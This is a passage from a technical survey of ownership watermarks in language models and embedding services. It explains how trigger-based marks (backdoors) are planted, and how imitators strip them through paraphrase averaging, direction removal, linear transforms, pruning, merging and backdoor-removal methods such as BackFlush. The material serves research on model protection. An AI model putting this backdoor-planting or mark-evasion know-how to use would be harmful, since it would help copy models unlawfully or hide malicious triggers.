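| Triggers in the text | Embedding returned | Cosine similarity to the target | Squared distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
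| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.32 | 1.37 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 3 | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

When a text contains four triggers, its embedding retains none of its meaning. Such texts are very rare, and most triggered texts contain only one. When Peng's group set $m$ to 1, so that a single trigger replaced the whole embedding, accuracy fell and the marked embeddings stood out in plots.

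### Comparing distances to the target

To check a suspect service, the firm submits two sets of artificial texts. Each text in the first set consists of four trigger words, and each text in the second consists of four non-trigger words. If the service runs a copy, the first set's embeddings should lie closer to the target than the second set's. Peng's group found that this works even when the imitator's training texts never contained four triggers together, because the copy learns to shift an embedding slightly toward the target for each trigger.

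They compare the two sets using the average cosine similarity to the target, the average squared distance to it (the squared L2 distance) and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The distance adds no information, since for vectors of length 1 it equals $2 - 2\cos$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks at the whole distribution of similarities and finds the point where the two sets differ most:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{trig}}(x) - F_{\text{ord}}(x) \right|,$$

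where $F(x)$ is the share of texts in a set whose similarity to the target is at most $x$. If 90% of the ordinary texts but only 30% of the triggered ones have a similarity below 0.1, then $D$ is at least 0.6. The p-value is the probability of so large a gap if both sets came from the same distribution. Peng's group suggest a threshold of 0.005 for claiming infringement.

The imitator in their experiments trained a BERT model with a small extra network on the embeddings of one dataset at a time. MIND is a collection of news articles in 18 categories, and Enron is a collection of e-mails for spam detection. The similarity differences below are cosines multiplied by 100:

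| Dataset | Accuracy without mark (%) | Accuracy with mark (%) | Similarity difference in the copy | p-value, marked | p-value, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.76 | 93.55 | 4.07 | below 10⁻⁵ | above 0.34 |
| MIND | 77.30 | 77.29 | 4.64 | below 10⁻⁵ | above 0.08 |
| AG News | 93.74 | 93.66 | 12.85 | below 10⁻⁹ | above 0.03 |
| Enron | 94.74 | 94.78 | 6.17 | below 10⁻⁶ | above 0.03 |

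The mark hardly changes the accuracies, which are for classifiers that use the embeddings as input. It is clearest on AG News, whose texts are more than four times as long as those in SST-2 and so can hold more triggers. The mark also appeared in copies with 29 million to 333 million parameters.

The shift is small, about 0.04 on SST-2 on a scale from −1 to 1. As with the chi-square test for labels, a tiny p-value shows that the shift is consistent, not that it is large. In the last column, Peng's group give only 0.03 as a lower bound for the unmarked copy on two datasets, so the usual threshold of 0.05 might have been too lenient.

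These unmarked copies learned from the same OpenAI service's embeddings before anyone had marked them. They show how a copy behaves without the mark, but an honest competitor's model, trained on other data and using different embedding coordinates, could behave differently.

An imitator can also evade the first version of the test by moving every number in the vector along by the same number of positions. Similarities between texts stay the same, so customers notice nothing, but the firm's stored target no longer matches. Peng's group therefore take the target from an ordinary text. Before the check, the firm asks the suspect service to embed this text and uses the resulting vector as the target, so the target is rearranged in the same way. On SST-2, the copy's similarity difference was 2.50 with this version, and the p-value was still below 10⁻⁵. Peng and colleagues prove that the result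 is the same under any other change that preserves similarities, such as a rotation. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) presents a fingerprinting method that also covers stretching the vectors and shifting them all in one direction, and such a shift alters cosines.

### Removing what the marked vectors have in common

EmbMarker adds the same secret target vector to the embedding of every triggered text, which an imitator can look for. In *WARDEN*, Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024) compared the purchased embeddings with those of an unrelated model. If two texts are much more similar in one model than in the other, their embeddings may share the target. They then removed the main directions shared by the suspicious embeddings. A combination of these directions matched the target with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

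A copy trained on the cleaned embeddings showed almost no trace of the mark. On AG News, its similarity difference was 0.27, compared with 12.76 without cleaning, while accuracy fell only from 93.52% to 92.87%. Accuracy fell more on SST-2, from 93.12% to 90.46%.

WARDEN, the group's repair, splits the triggers into several sets and gives each set its own target. An imitator has to find all the targets, because the firm needs only one to survive. But accepting the best of several results also makes the firm more likely to accuse an innocent service. With five independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, an unmarked model would test positive at least once about 23% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$. Shetty, Teng and colleagues saw false positives on unmarked models when they used many targets. They advise also checking the similarity difference and choosing the number of targets after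 a trial. Dividing the threshold by the number of targets would be a simple correction.

*Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme, ESpeW, that avoids the common component. It replaces only the 20% of numbers in an embedding that are closest to zero, using the numbers at the same positions in the target. With ten-number embeddings, one text might receive target values in positions 3 and 7 and another in positions 1 and 9. Both embeddings move towards the target, but they have no changed position in common.

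When Wang's group removed 50 common directions from SST-2 embeddings, EmbMarker and WARDEN failed their test, while ESpeW passed with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹. Even removing 1,000 directions did not help the imitator, and it reduced accuracy to 73.57%.

The attack made ESpeW's mark look stronger, raising its similarity difference from 6.46 to 65.11. EmbMarker's difference also rose, from 9.71 to 85.20, when Wang's group removed just one direction. A likely reason is that all embeddings from this service share a large component, which keeps their cosines close together. Removing it would spread the cosines out, so the same shift would produce a larger difference. Similarity differences from before and after such an attack are therefore hard to compare.

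### Rewording the texts

EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW all depend on particular words, but an imitator can reword the texts before buying their embeddings. In *WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024), the imitator buys embeddings for several paraphrases of each text and trains on their average. If the original contains one trigger, which gives the target a weight of 1/4, and only one of four paraphrases keeps that trigger, the average weight falls to 1/16.

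They measured the damage by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered text is closer to the target than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 50% means the two kinds are indistinguishable. With paraphrases from GPT-3.5, WARDEN's AUC fell from 97.40% to 68.90% on Enron and from 98.10% to 79.40% on MIND. It stayed at 100% on AG News, probably because paraphrasing a long text often adds new triggers by accident. An imitator could avoid this by using shorter texts.

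WET does without triggers. The service multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix $T$ and scales the result to length 1:

$$e_p = \frac{T e_o}{\lVert T e_o \rVert}.$$

Each row of $T$ has 25 entries that are not zero, and each row is the previous one moved along by one place. To check a suspect service, the firm submits a text, applies the inverse transformation $T^+$ to the answer and compares the result with its own original embedding of that text. Averaging paraphrases does not remove the mark, because the average of several transformed vectors is the transformed version of an average:

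$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} T e_i = T\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} e_i\right).$$

WET's AUC was 100% on all four datasets, with and without paraphrasing, and a single text could be enough to check for the mark. The comparison embeddings were marked with a different secret matrix, so the result shows that the test can distinguish one owner's key from another's. It is weaker evidence that the test can distinguish a marked service from an unmarked one.

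In exchange for this robustness, WET's embeddings lose almost all similarity to the originals, with cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.01 in a later retest. Classifiers trained on them work nearly as well as those trained on the originals, but a customer with a database of older embeddings would have to buy them all again. Shetty, Xu and Lau tested only simple classification and leave tasks such as search to future work. They also warn that recovering one row of the matrix reveals all the others.

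The firm also has to receive all the numbers in the right order. In the same retest, shifting the numbers by 100 places raised WET's p-value above 0.7 on every dataset. When the imitator kept only 1,024 of the 1,536 numbers, the firm could not apply the inverse matrix.

### Meaning as the trigger

Paraphrasing a text changes its words but should leave its embedding in roughly the same place. Schemes from 2025 onwards use that place as the trigger. *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compresses the embeddings with a secret matrix and divides the smaller space into regions. It picks some of the regions at random and gives each its own target, taken from the embedding of a real text. It then mixes some of that target into the embedding of any text that falls into the region. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) also uses meaning to choose which embeddings to mark.

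RegionMarker passed all of its designers' tests on SST-2, including paraphrasing the texts, removing common directions, and rearranging or deleting numbers in the vectors. But using meaning as the trigger makes false positives more likely. If one region contains sports news and its target comes from a text about football, any competent model will place those texts close to the target. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test will then correctly find that the two groups of texts differ, although nobody planted the difference.

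Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) seem to have found this in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*. They ran RegionMarker's test on copies trained on unmarked embeddings. The p-value was below 0.006 on Enron and below 10⁻¹⁰ on AG News and MIND, so the firm would have accused all three. Chen's group was presenting a rival scheme and had to rebuild RegionMarker from its published description because there was no official code. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and choosing the smallest p-value from several regions makes false accusations more likely.

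Their own scheme, GeoMark, uses a single target and keeps the marked regions away from it. The firm first picks the embedding $w$ of a real text as the target. It then picks five anchor embeddings one after another, each as far as possible from $w$ and from the anchors already chosen. The 4% of texts closest to each anchor carry the mark:

$$e_p = \frac{e_o + 0.4\,w}{\lVert e_o + 0.4\,w \rVert}.$$

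In unmarked copies, texts near the anchors were usually further from the target than other texts, with similarity differences from −2.66 to 0.11. In marked copies, they were closer to the target, with differences from 3.26 to 10.01. Chen's group use a one-sided test, which counts only movement towards the target, and its p-values for unmarked copies were all above 0.38. When anchors were chosen at random, some runs on unmarked copies gave p-values below 0.05, so the anchors' distance from the target matters.

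GeoMark survived every attack that Chen's group tried. Its weakest result was a p-value below 0.002, on reworded SST-2 sentences. It adds 0.017 milliseconds of computation per query. These results are encouraging, but there has been little time for anyone to design an attack specifically against GeoMark.

The verdicts on older schemes should make one cautious. Three groups removed common directions from WARDEN's embeddings on SST-2, with similar settings, and got quite different results:

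| Tested by | p-value after the attack | Threshold | Verdict on WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | above 0.08 | 0.001 | Mark removed |
| Yang, Cheng and colleagues | below 0.02 | 0.05 | Mark survives |
| Chen and colleagues | below 0.0001 | 0.05 | Mark survives |

Different thresholds explain part of the disagreement. By Wang's standard, a p-value just below 0.02 would be a failure, and so would RegionMarker's own result after this attack, which Yang, Cheng and colleagues report only as below 0.05. But the p-values also differ by orders of magnitude, which suggests that details of the attack or of the copy's training strongly affect the result. Chen's group still count WARDEN as broken because it failed on MIND.

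### A linear change that leaves the labels alone

Rearranging numbers is one example of an invertible linear change, meaning a multiplication by a matrix $Q$ that somebody could undo. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *NSMARK*, study such changes for the earlier case, in which the company has the actual weights of a pre-trained model. The owner might have put a mark in the vector that the model passes to the classifier head. If the company multiplies this vector by $Q$ and multiplies the head's weights by the inverse of $Q$, the two changes cancel out:

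$$(W Q^{-1})(Q v) = W v .$$

Take the triggered vector $v = (1, 1)$ and the head weights $w = (0.5, 0.3)$, which give a score of 0.8, and let

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector becomes $(3, 2)$ and the head weights become $(0.2, 0.1)$. The score is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, as before. Every text keeps its label, so the company's customers notice nothing and marks that the owner reads from labels are unaffected. But an owner who expects to find $(1, 1)$ in the vector finds $(3, 2)$ instead. The change requires no training and no knowledge of the mark.

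An embedding service has less freedom to change its vectors than a classification service, whose customers see only the output of the classification head. An embedding service sells the vectors themselves, and a change that stretches some directions more than others also changes which texts count as similar.

### Why the null space stays the same

Zhao's group found that no such $Q$ can alter the linear relations between the vectors. If the vectors of several texts are the columns of a matrix $A$, the null space of $A$ contains every list of weights $x$ with $Ax = 0$, that is, every list for which the weighted sum of the vectors is zero.

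Suppose three texts have the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The first two add up to the third, so the weights $(1, 1, -1)$ are in the null space:

$$A x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q A x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

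All three vectors have changed, but the first two still add up to the third. This holds for any $Q$, because $Q(Ax) = Q \cdot 0 = 0$. An invertible $Q$ also creates no new relations, because applying $Q^{-1}$ shows that any relation among the changed vectors also holds among the originals. In an unrelated model, the third text might have the vector $(2, 1)$. The same weights then give $(-1, 0)$ instead of zero, so the relation fails.

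For a model like BERT, Zhao's group use 1,500 texts with 768 numbers each. With so many more texts than numbers, there are at least 732 independent relations. The owner stores them as the columns of a matrix $N$, obtains the suspect model's vectors $A$ for the same texts and computes the null space matching degree:

$$\mathrm{NSMD} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{p} \sqrt{|H_{ij}|}, \qquad H = A N,$$

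where $n$ is the length of a vector and $p$ the number of columns in $N$. Despite the name, a perfect match gives zero. The square root makes small deviations count for more.

NSmark combines this score with a signature. A single trigger, which the owner derives from a digital signature as in PLMmark, makes the model produce vectors from which a small extra network can read 256 signature bits. The extraction rate here is the share of bits that come out correctly. The scores before any fine-tuning were:

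| Model | NSMD, unmarked | NSMD, marked | NSMD after the linear change | Extraction rate after the linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.95 | 0.000003 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa | 61.24 | 0.000003 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| DeBERTa | 87.88 | 0.000003 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| XLNet | 76.74 | 0.000003 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Before the linear change, the extraction rate was 1.00 for all four pre-trained language models, including DeBERTa and XLNet. The change destroys the signature but barely affects the null space score (NSMD). Zhao's group accept a claim if the extraction rate is above 0.6 or, failing that, if the NSMD is below 43.

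An unmarked model can also score near zero, because every model has a null space for a given set of texts. The score would therefore work just as well for recognising an exact copy of an unmarked model. The trigger becomes important once somebody has fine-tuned the copy, because fine-tuning changes the vectors of ordinary texts but largely preserves those of triggered texts. After fine-tuning, the marked BERT models scored between 21.96 and 29.77 with triggered texts, but between 64.55 and 76.20 with ordinary texts, much like unmarked models. One marked model, RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, scored 50.17 and would have failed on this score alone, though its signature was still readable.

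The score also doesn't show who trained the model. Zhao and colleagues note that a forger could submit a matrix $N$ with extremely small entries, which makes the result small for any model. An authority could prevent this by requiring columns of length 1. But anyone who can obtain a model's vectors for the chosen texts can calculate a genuine null space from them, and it will match perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose adding a timestamp to the owner's key, so that the authority can compare it with the model's release date.

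### What the owner must be able to see

Papers on these schemes generally call their tests black-box, but the tests require far more than the sentiment service in the first example provides:

| Scheme | What the owner needs from the suspect service | What the owner must keep |
|---|---|---|
| EmbMarker, WARDEN, ESpeW | Embeddings of triggered and ordinary texts, and of the target text if the numbers may have moved | Trigger words and target text |
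| WET | Complete embeddings with their numbers in the original order | Secret matrix and the original embeddings of the test texts |
| RegionMarker, GeoMark | Embeddings of texts inside and outside the marked regions | The regions and target texts |
| NSmark | Vectors from below the classifier head for 1,500 texts | Signature, extra network and null space matrix |

NSmark needs complete vectors because its matrix product uses every number in them. The similarity tests can work with partial vectors. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, WARDEN, ESpeW and GeoMark all still worked after the imitator removed a third of the numbers from each embedding.

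If the unlicensed company sold embeddings from its copy, the firm could test them for any mark it had planted. But the company sells only film-review labels, so the firm has no vectors to compare with a target or multiply by a null space matrix.

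## Whether the mark survives fine-tuning, pruning and retesting

By the time the firm queries the sentiment service, the company has at least fine-tuned its copy of the model on film reviews. It may also have compressed the copy to save money, or altered it to remove a mark it suspects is there.

A mark survives a change if the owner can still read it in a model that is still worth using. Replacing every weight with a random number would erase any mark, but it would also make the model useless. How much accuracy a company that copied the model can give up depends on its alternatives. If the copied model scores 93% on film reviews and a free model scores 91%, a removal method that lowers accuracy by three points defeats the purpose of copying, because the result is worse than the free model.

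The extraction rate can't show whether a mark survived if the model no longer works. If a bad training run leaves a classifier that labels every text "positive", PLMmark's rate is 100%, because the bare trigger and every negative review containing it get the same label. The extraction rate Gu and colleagues used in 2022 is 100% if the target label was "positive" and 0% if it was "negative". The chi-square test they used in 2023 gives a confidence of zero, because the label counts are the same with and without the trigger. Any test of survival therefore has to report the model's accuracy along with the extraction rate.

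### Ordinary fine-tuning

Honest customers fine-tune models too, so fine-tuning is not in itself an attack. But it can erase the mark, because customers' texts seldom contain the trigger and the training error therefore hardly depends on whether the model still reacts to it. The model is less likely to lose its knowledge of English, because that would raise the error. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for the loss of abilities that new training data do not exercise.

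The learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data) largely determine how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In their 2022 tests, Gu and colleagues varied the learning rate but always used three epochs.

The 2023 study by Gu and colleagues varied both settings for a marked BERT model on IMDB. Confidence stayed high at learning rates below 0.00007, although accuracy was already falling. At 0.0001, fine-tuning no longer converged and confidence dropped to zero. The test also gives zero for a classifier with only one label. The same learning rate caused no problems on SST-2 in the 2022 study, so the effect of a high learning rate depends on the dataset.

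The confidence stayed close to 100% with up to ten epochs of fine-tuning. Gu's group suggest that the weights settle after a certain number of epochs and that further training then doesn't affect the mark. This is plausible, but the confidence would also stay high if the mark had weakened considerably. In a balanced batch of 100 reviews, it would still be 99.6% if the trigger changed the model's label to "positive" for only 20 of the 50 negative reviews.

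### Pruning and resetting layers

The usual purpose of pruning is to make a model smaller. Gu and colleagues write the pruned weights as

$$\theta_p = \theta_s - m \cdot \theta_s,$$

where $\theta_s$ stands for the weights of the fine-tuned model and $m$ is 1 for each weight that pruning deletes and 0 for the others. The size of the change depends on which weights pruning removes. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution around zero, deleting the smallest half of them changes the layer by only about 27% of its length as a vector. Deleting the smallest 80% changes it by about 59%.

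Disturbing the weights during marking should help the mark survive pruning. Gu's group fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on IMDB and SST-2, then pruned up to half of the weights. Marks trained with disturbed weights survived substantially better than marks trained without. Disturbing the weights had made almost no difference after fine-tuning alone, so the pruning results are the main evidence that it helps.

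Li and colleagues also tested PLMmark by deleting whole neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and then fine-tuning the remaining model. They chose which neurons to delete by how strongly they respond to clean texts, since neurons that respond weakly may serve the trigger. PLMmark's extraction rate was still very high with 80% of these neurons deleted, and by the time it began to fall, accuracy was falling too.

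The 80% in this test and the 50% in the other are not comparable, because Li's group pruned neurons in some layers and then fine-tuned the model to repair the damage, whereas Gu's group pruned individual weights after fine-tuning.

Li's group also randomly reset the weights of the last layer, the pooler (a small layer between the CLS vector and the classifier head), or both before fine-tuning. PLMmark hardly changed, while NeuBA and POR were vulnerable. The group says this is because NeuBA and POR constrain the exact vector at the top of the model, while PLMmark's training separates triggered texts from ordinary ones in lower layers. PLMmark's loss also acts on the output vector, so it doesn't guarantee separation in the lower layers, but the result suggests that it happens.

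Both experiments used only SST-2, which the group picked because all three methods had high rates there. SST-2 is an easy case for PLMmark, whose rate there was close to 100% before any pruning. On AG News with RoBERTa, the rate starts at 68.36%, which leaves much less room for it to fall.

### Retests on seven datasets

Groups that propose a new mark usually run older ones for comparison, and these runs give a less favourable picture. Masrani and colleagues marked BERT with two versions of the 2022 method and with NeuBA, then fine-tuned each model for three epochs. One version had a mark for PAWS, the paraphrase collection, and the other had a joint mark for PAWS and MNLI. The extraction rates, in per cent, were:

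| Fine-tuned on | Mark for PAWS | Mark for PAWS and MNLI | NeuBA, best of six triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 31.9 | 15.6 | 77.4 |
| SST-2 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 75.4 |
| MNLI | 19.2 | 43.9 | 98.8 |
| SNLI | 13.8 | 27.8 | 85.7 |
| AG News | 1.8 | 11.9 | 23.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11.9 | 25.7 | 100.0 |
| PAWS | 26.1 | 55.3 | 47.0 |
| Average | 27.3 | 35.7 | 72.5 |

The first two averages are well below many of the 2022 results, which were above 90%. But six of the seven datasets belong to tasks for which the first mark was not made, and Gu and colleagues had already reported that such marks transfer badly. Their PAWS mark reached 17.56% on IMDB and 7.02% on SNLI, less than in the retest. The average of 27.3% mostly reflects how the mark performs when the owner wrongly guesses the customer's task, so it does not show that fine-tuning erased a mark that had been there.

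The results disagree more where the owner guessed correctly. On PAWS itself, the PAWS mark reached 67.39% in the original tests but 26.1% in the retest. On SNLI, an inference task like MNLI, the MNLI mark reached 99.71% in the original tests and a joint mark for three tasks reached 74.63%, but the joint mark reached only 27.8% in the retest. Masrani's group used the published training settings but dropped the "contradiction" label from both inference datasets. This changes the task, but it cannot explain the gap on PAWS.

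Masrani and colleagues also fine-tuned for ten epochs on five tasks and report that the 2022 mark disappeared after one epoch on most of them, but not on SST-2 or IMDB. They say it survived on those two because it was made for sentiment tasks, although the marks in their main comparison were made for PAWS and MNLI. If this mark was made for sentiment tasks, it would hardly have worked on the others, however brief the fine-tuning.

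### Retests in medicine, finance and law

Cheng and colleagues tested PLMmark and POR on BERT-style models for three specialised fields. They also applied each test to the unmarked model, which makes the figures easier to judge. All of them are percentages:

| Task | PLMmark, marked | PLMmark, unmarked | POR, marked | POR, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical entity recognition | 4.30 | 4.28 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
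| Medical relation extraction | 58.18 | 11.60 | 48.83 | 1.40 |
| Medical question answering | 41.43 | 17.14 | 17.14 | 10.00 |
| Financial sentiment | 78.18 | 5.44 | 56.49 | 1.89 |
| Financial news titles | 89.52 | 28.30 | 91.61 | 19.08 |
| Legal document labels | 21.44 | 21.37 | 68.74 | 14.43 |
| Legal multiple choice | 4.37 | 1.04 | 15.60 | 2.58 |

Li and colleagues proposed that a claim succeeds if the rate is at least 50 points above that of an unmarked model. PLMmark passes this test on two of the seven tasks and POR on three. On medical entity recognition and legal document labelling, PLMmark's rates are almost the same with and without the mark, so an owner would have no evidence.

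Two of the failures are probably due to the form of the task. In entity recognition, the model labels every token, for instance as part of a disease name, so the head takes the vectors of individual tokens as input. POR's training moves the CLS vector and deliberately keeps the others where they were, so the mark never reaches the head. PLMmark has the same problem if it marks the CLS vector.

In multiple choice, a model usually scores each answer together with the question and picks the highest score. If a trigger in the question gives all these texts nearly the same vector, their scores are also nearly the same, and tiny differences decide the choice. Both marks depend on a head that assigns a single vector to one of a few fixed classes. The two financial tasks fit this description best, and PLMmark has its highest rates on them.

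Other failures may come from the retest itself. Cheng's group found that POR lowered the model's score on legal multiple-choice questions from 76.00 to 41.15. POR is supposed to leave the vectors of ordinary texts unchanged, and in earlier tests it hardly reduced accuracy. A loss of 35 points suggests that something went wrong when the group trained this model, so its extraction rate is weak evidence about POR in general.

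### One mark, several measures

Several groups have tested NeuBA on the same two datasets, so it shows how much the choice of measure matters. Li's group tested both the version that NeuBA's developers had published and one that they trained themselves:

| Tested by | What the percentage measures | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, published version | Texts that take the bare trigger's label, average over triggers | 34.42 | 5.11 |
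| Li and colleagues, own version | The same | 66.39 | 28.97 |
| Du and colleagues | Texts that take the most frequent label, average over triggers | 11.92 | – |
| Masrani and colleagues | Texts that take the bare trigger's label, best of six triggers | 75.4 | 23.1 |
| Gu and colleagues, 2023 | Confidence that the label counts differ | 0.00 | 20.36 |

Picking the best of six triggers raises the figure. If the six rates were 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90%, the best would be 90% and the average 40%. To be fair, the best rate should be compared with the best of six on unmarked models, which is also higher than the average for those models. The AG News column mixes two tasks, because Masrani's group kept only two of the four topics.

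These differences do not explain why one group got 75.4% on SST-2 and another got 0.00. If a trigger moved three quarters of the negative sentences in a balanced batch of 100, the chi-square statistic would be about 33 and the confidence practically 100%. A confidence of zero means that the trigger barely changed the label counts, so the two marked models must have behaved differently.

One likely reason is chance in training. The rate of 75.4% has a standard deviation of 41.2 percentage points, which is about what three runs at 99%, 99% and 28% would give. A single run could make NeuBA look almost perfect or nearly useless. The choice of symbol also matters a great deal, as Masrani and colleagues note.

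The testers also had an interest in the results, since every group in the table was presenting a rival method. NeuBA's own developers do not appear in it. This can affect the results even if everyone acts in good faith, because a group spends months adjusting its own method and may run the older ones only once, with their default settings. Masrani and colleagues chose the threshold for their mark to separate the right key from wrong keys as well as possible, and tested it on texts that an ordinary model had classified correctly and confidently. Their method averaged about 96% on the seven datasets, but it scored between 25% and 100% when Cheng and colleagues ran it on their own datasets.

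Another difficulty is that Cheng's group compare different kinds of mark by a single extraction rate. Equal rates are not equally strong evidence here, because PLMmark's test checks whether labels change when the trigger is present, while the test for the group's own mark checks whether labels stay the same when one word replaces another.

Neither Masrani's group nor Cheng's group tested the contrastive method that Gu and colleagues published in 2023. Its results are the best of any label-based method, but its own developers ran the tests, on three datasets where each text gets one of two or four labels.

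### Compressing and merging models

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. With 8 bits, a weight can take 256 values, and with 4 bits only 16. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the possible values are about 0.008 apart with 8 bits and 0.13 apart with 4, so 4-bit quantisation changes the model far more.

Cheng and colleagues tested quantisation on one task per field. They also tested model merging, which combines a model's weights with those of others and can dilute a reaction that only one of them has. The first number in each pair is the F1 score, which balances wrong answers against missed ones, and the second is the extraction rate:

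| Task and mark | Unchanged | 8 bits | 4 bits | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations, POR | 84.05 / 48.83 | 83.78 / 43.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 81.71 / 36.18 |
| Medical relations, PLMmark | 82.86 / 58.18 | 81.01 / 64.65 | 66.89 / 4.64 | 82.45 / 8.17 |
| Financial sentiment, POR | 82.73 / 56.49 | 81.37 / 53.99 | 49.27 / 10.97 | 82.36 / 3.20 |
| Financial sentiment, PLMmark | 81.30 / 78.18 | 81.05 / 75.05 | 53.92 / 31.44 | 81.80 / 17.53 |
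| Legal labels, POR | 65.14 / 68.74 | 65.52 / 67.93 | 65.09 / 64.61 | 66.20 / 23.85 |
| Legal labels, PLMmark | 71.13 / 21.44 | 71.11 / 21.87 | 68.84 / 33.29 | 71.09 / 23.49 |

Quantising to 8 bits changed no extraction rate by more than seven points. At 4 bits, the marks in the medical and financial models largely disappeared, but the models also lost much of their usefulness. The legal model with POR kept both its F1 score and its mark at 4 bits. By the definition of survival used here, quantisation removed none of the marks, yet Cheng's group list both POR and PLMmark as not robust against it.

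Merging weakens the mark much more. PLMmark's rate on financial sentiment fell from 78.18% to 17.53% while the F1 score rose slightly, and POR's rate fell from 56.49% to 3.20% while F1 dropped by less than half a point. A company that merged its copy this way would remove most of the evidence against it with little or no loss in sentiment performance.

### Training a new model on the copy's answers

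The company could also train a new model to imitate its copy, which is called distillation. Cheng and colleagues distilled a medical model using 2 gigabytes of general text and report that the new model did not effectively learn the older marks.

The likely reason is that the training texts don't contain the triggers, which is also why rare triggers were useless for embedding services. The experiment covers only one field, but the reasoning applies to any mark that ordinary texts don't activate. Distillation is less attractive to a company that already has the weights, because the company would have to pay for more training and might end up with a weaker model.

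### Cleaning a model of unknown backdoors

A company may also remove an ownership mark without looking for it. Models from public websites can contain malicious backdoors, and security researchers are developing ways to remove these backdoors without knowing their triggers. The owner's mark is also a backdoor, so these methods may remove it too.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for removing backdoors on three text generators from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Each model had both malicious backdoors and an ownership mark. Six of the methods, including merging and one of the group's own two variants, erased the ownership mark in all three models. The group's other variant cut the malicious triggers' success rate to below 1% and left the mark readable.

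Rachapudi's group attribute the difference to how strongly each variant changes the weights. This seems incomplete, because a change small enough to leave the mark intact should also leave a backdoor of the same kind intact. One of the older methods had the opposite effect, erasing the mark while 44% to 60% of the malicious triggers still worked. Whether one backdoor survives is therefore a poor guide to whether another in the same model will. The group also record only whether the mark is present, so a badly weakened mark that still passed would look intact.

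All six methods that erased the mark made the generators noticeably worse. Mistral's perplexity on simple stories, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose from 5.73 to between 8.37 and 16.14. Merging alone raised it to 15.12, but barely affected the classifiers in the previous table. A classifier only has to put each text in the right class, so it can probably tolerate more disturbance than a model that has to choose every next word. If so, removing a mark does the least damage for companies that sell only labels.

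## Why most methods stopped at classification

Most of these tests look for the mark in a classifier's labels, although language models were already translating, summarising and answering questions when this work began. The 2022 paper by Gu and colleagues opens by naming T5 and GPT-3, which generate text, but its experiments use only BERT on four classification tasks. Their 2023 paper lists the restriction to BERT-style models and text classification as a limitation and leaves T5 and GPT-3 for later. In defining the problem PLMmark solves, Li and colleagues assume that every client adds a classifier to the pre-trained model.

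There are four plausible explanations. Labels are easy to count, a classifier's answer depends on a single vector, the owner does not know the customer's head, and BERT and classification datasets were what researchers had at hand. Some tasks share only part of these features with sentiment classification, which helps to separate the explanations:

| Task | Few possible answers? | One vector decides the answer? | New output layer? |
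|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Named entity recognition | Yes, for each token | No, one vector per token | Yes |
| Multiple choice with a BERT-style model | Yes | No, one vector per option | Yes |
| Generator asked for "yes" or "no" | Yes, in practice | Yes, if the answer is one token | Usually not |
| Translation, summaries or chat | No | No, a new vector for each token | Usually not |

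### Which works count as classification-only

Masrani and colleagues write that earlier black-box methods were "typically limited" to either classification or natural-language generation. Four of the six works they cite for classification fit that category: the methods of Yadollahi's group, Gu's group (2022) and Li's group, and NeuBA, whose developers tested it on classifiers.

The other two do not. Peng's group read their mark from embeddings and used classification mainly to check that the marked embeddings were still useful. Masrani's group call this an "adjacent problem" later in the paper. The remaining work has even less to do with labels. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) marks the output of translation and summarisation services.

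The mistake matters because Masrani and colleagues also state that, to their knowledge, no earlier black-box method existed for sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another. CATER was designed for these models, but it protects them against a different kind of copying, so the statement is defensible if it refers only to marks in a model's weights.

### CATER: a mark in the choice of synonyms

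CATER is meant to help a firm that sells translations or summaries recognise a model trained to imitate them. An earlier scheme by some of the same researchers always replaced certain words with chosen synonyms, so that the imitation would learn the same preference. But this made the replaced words unusually rare and their substitutes unusually common, so an imitator could find them by comparing word frequencies.

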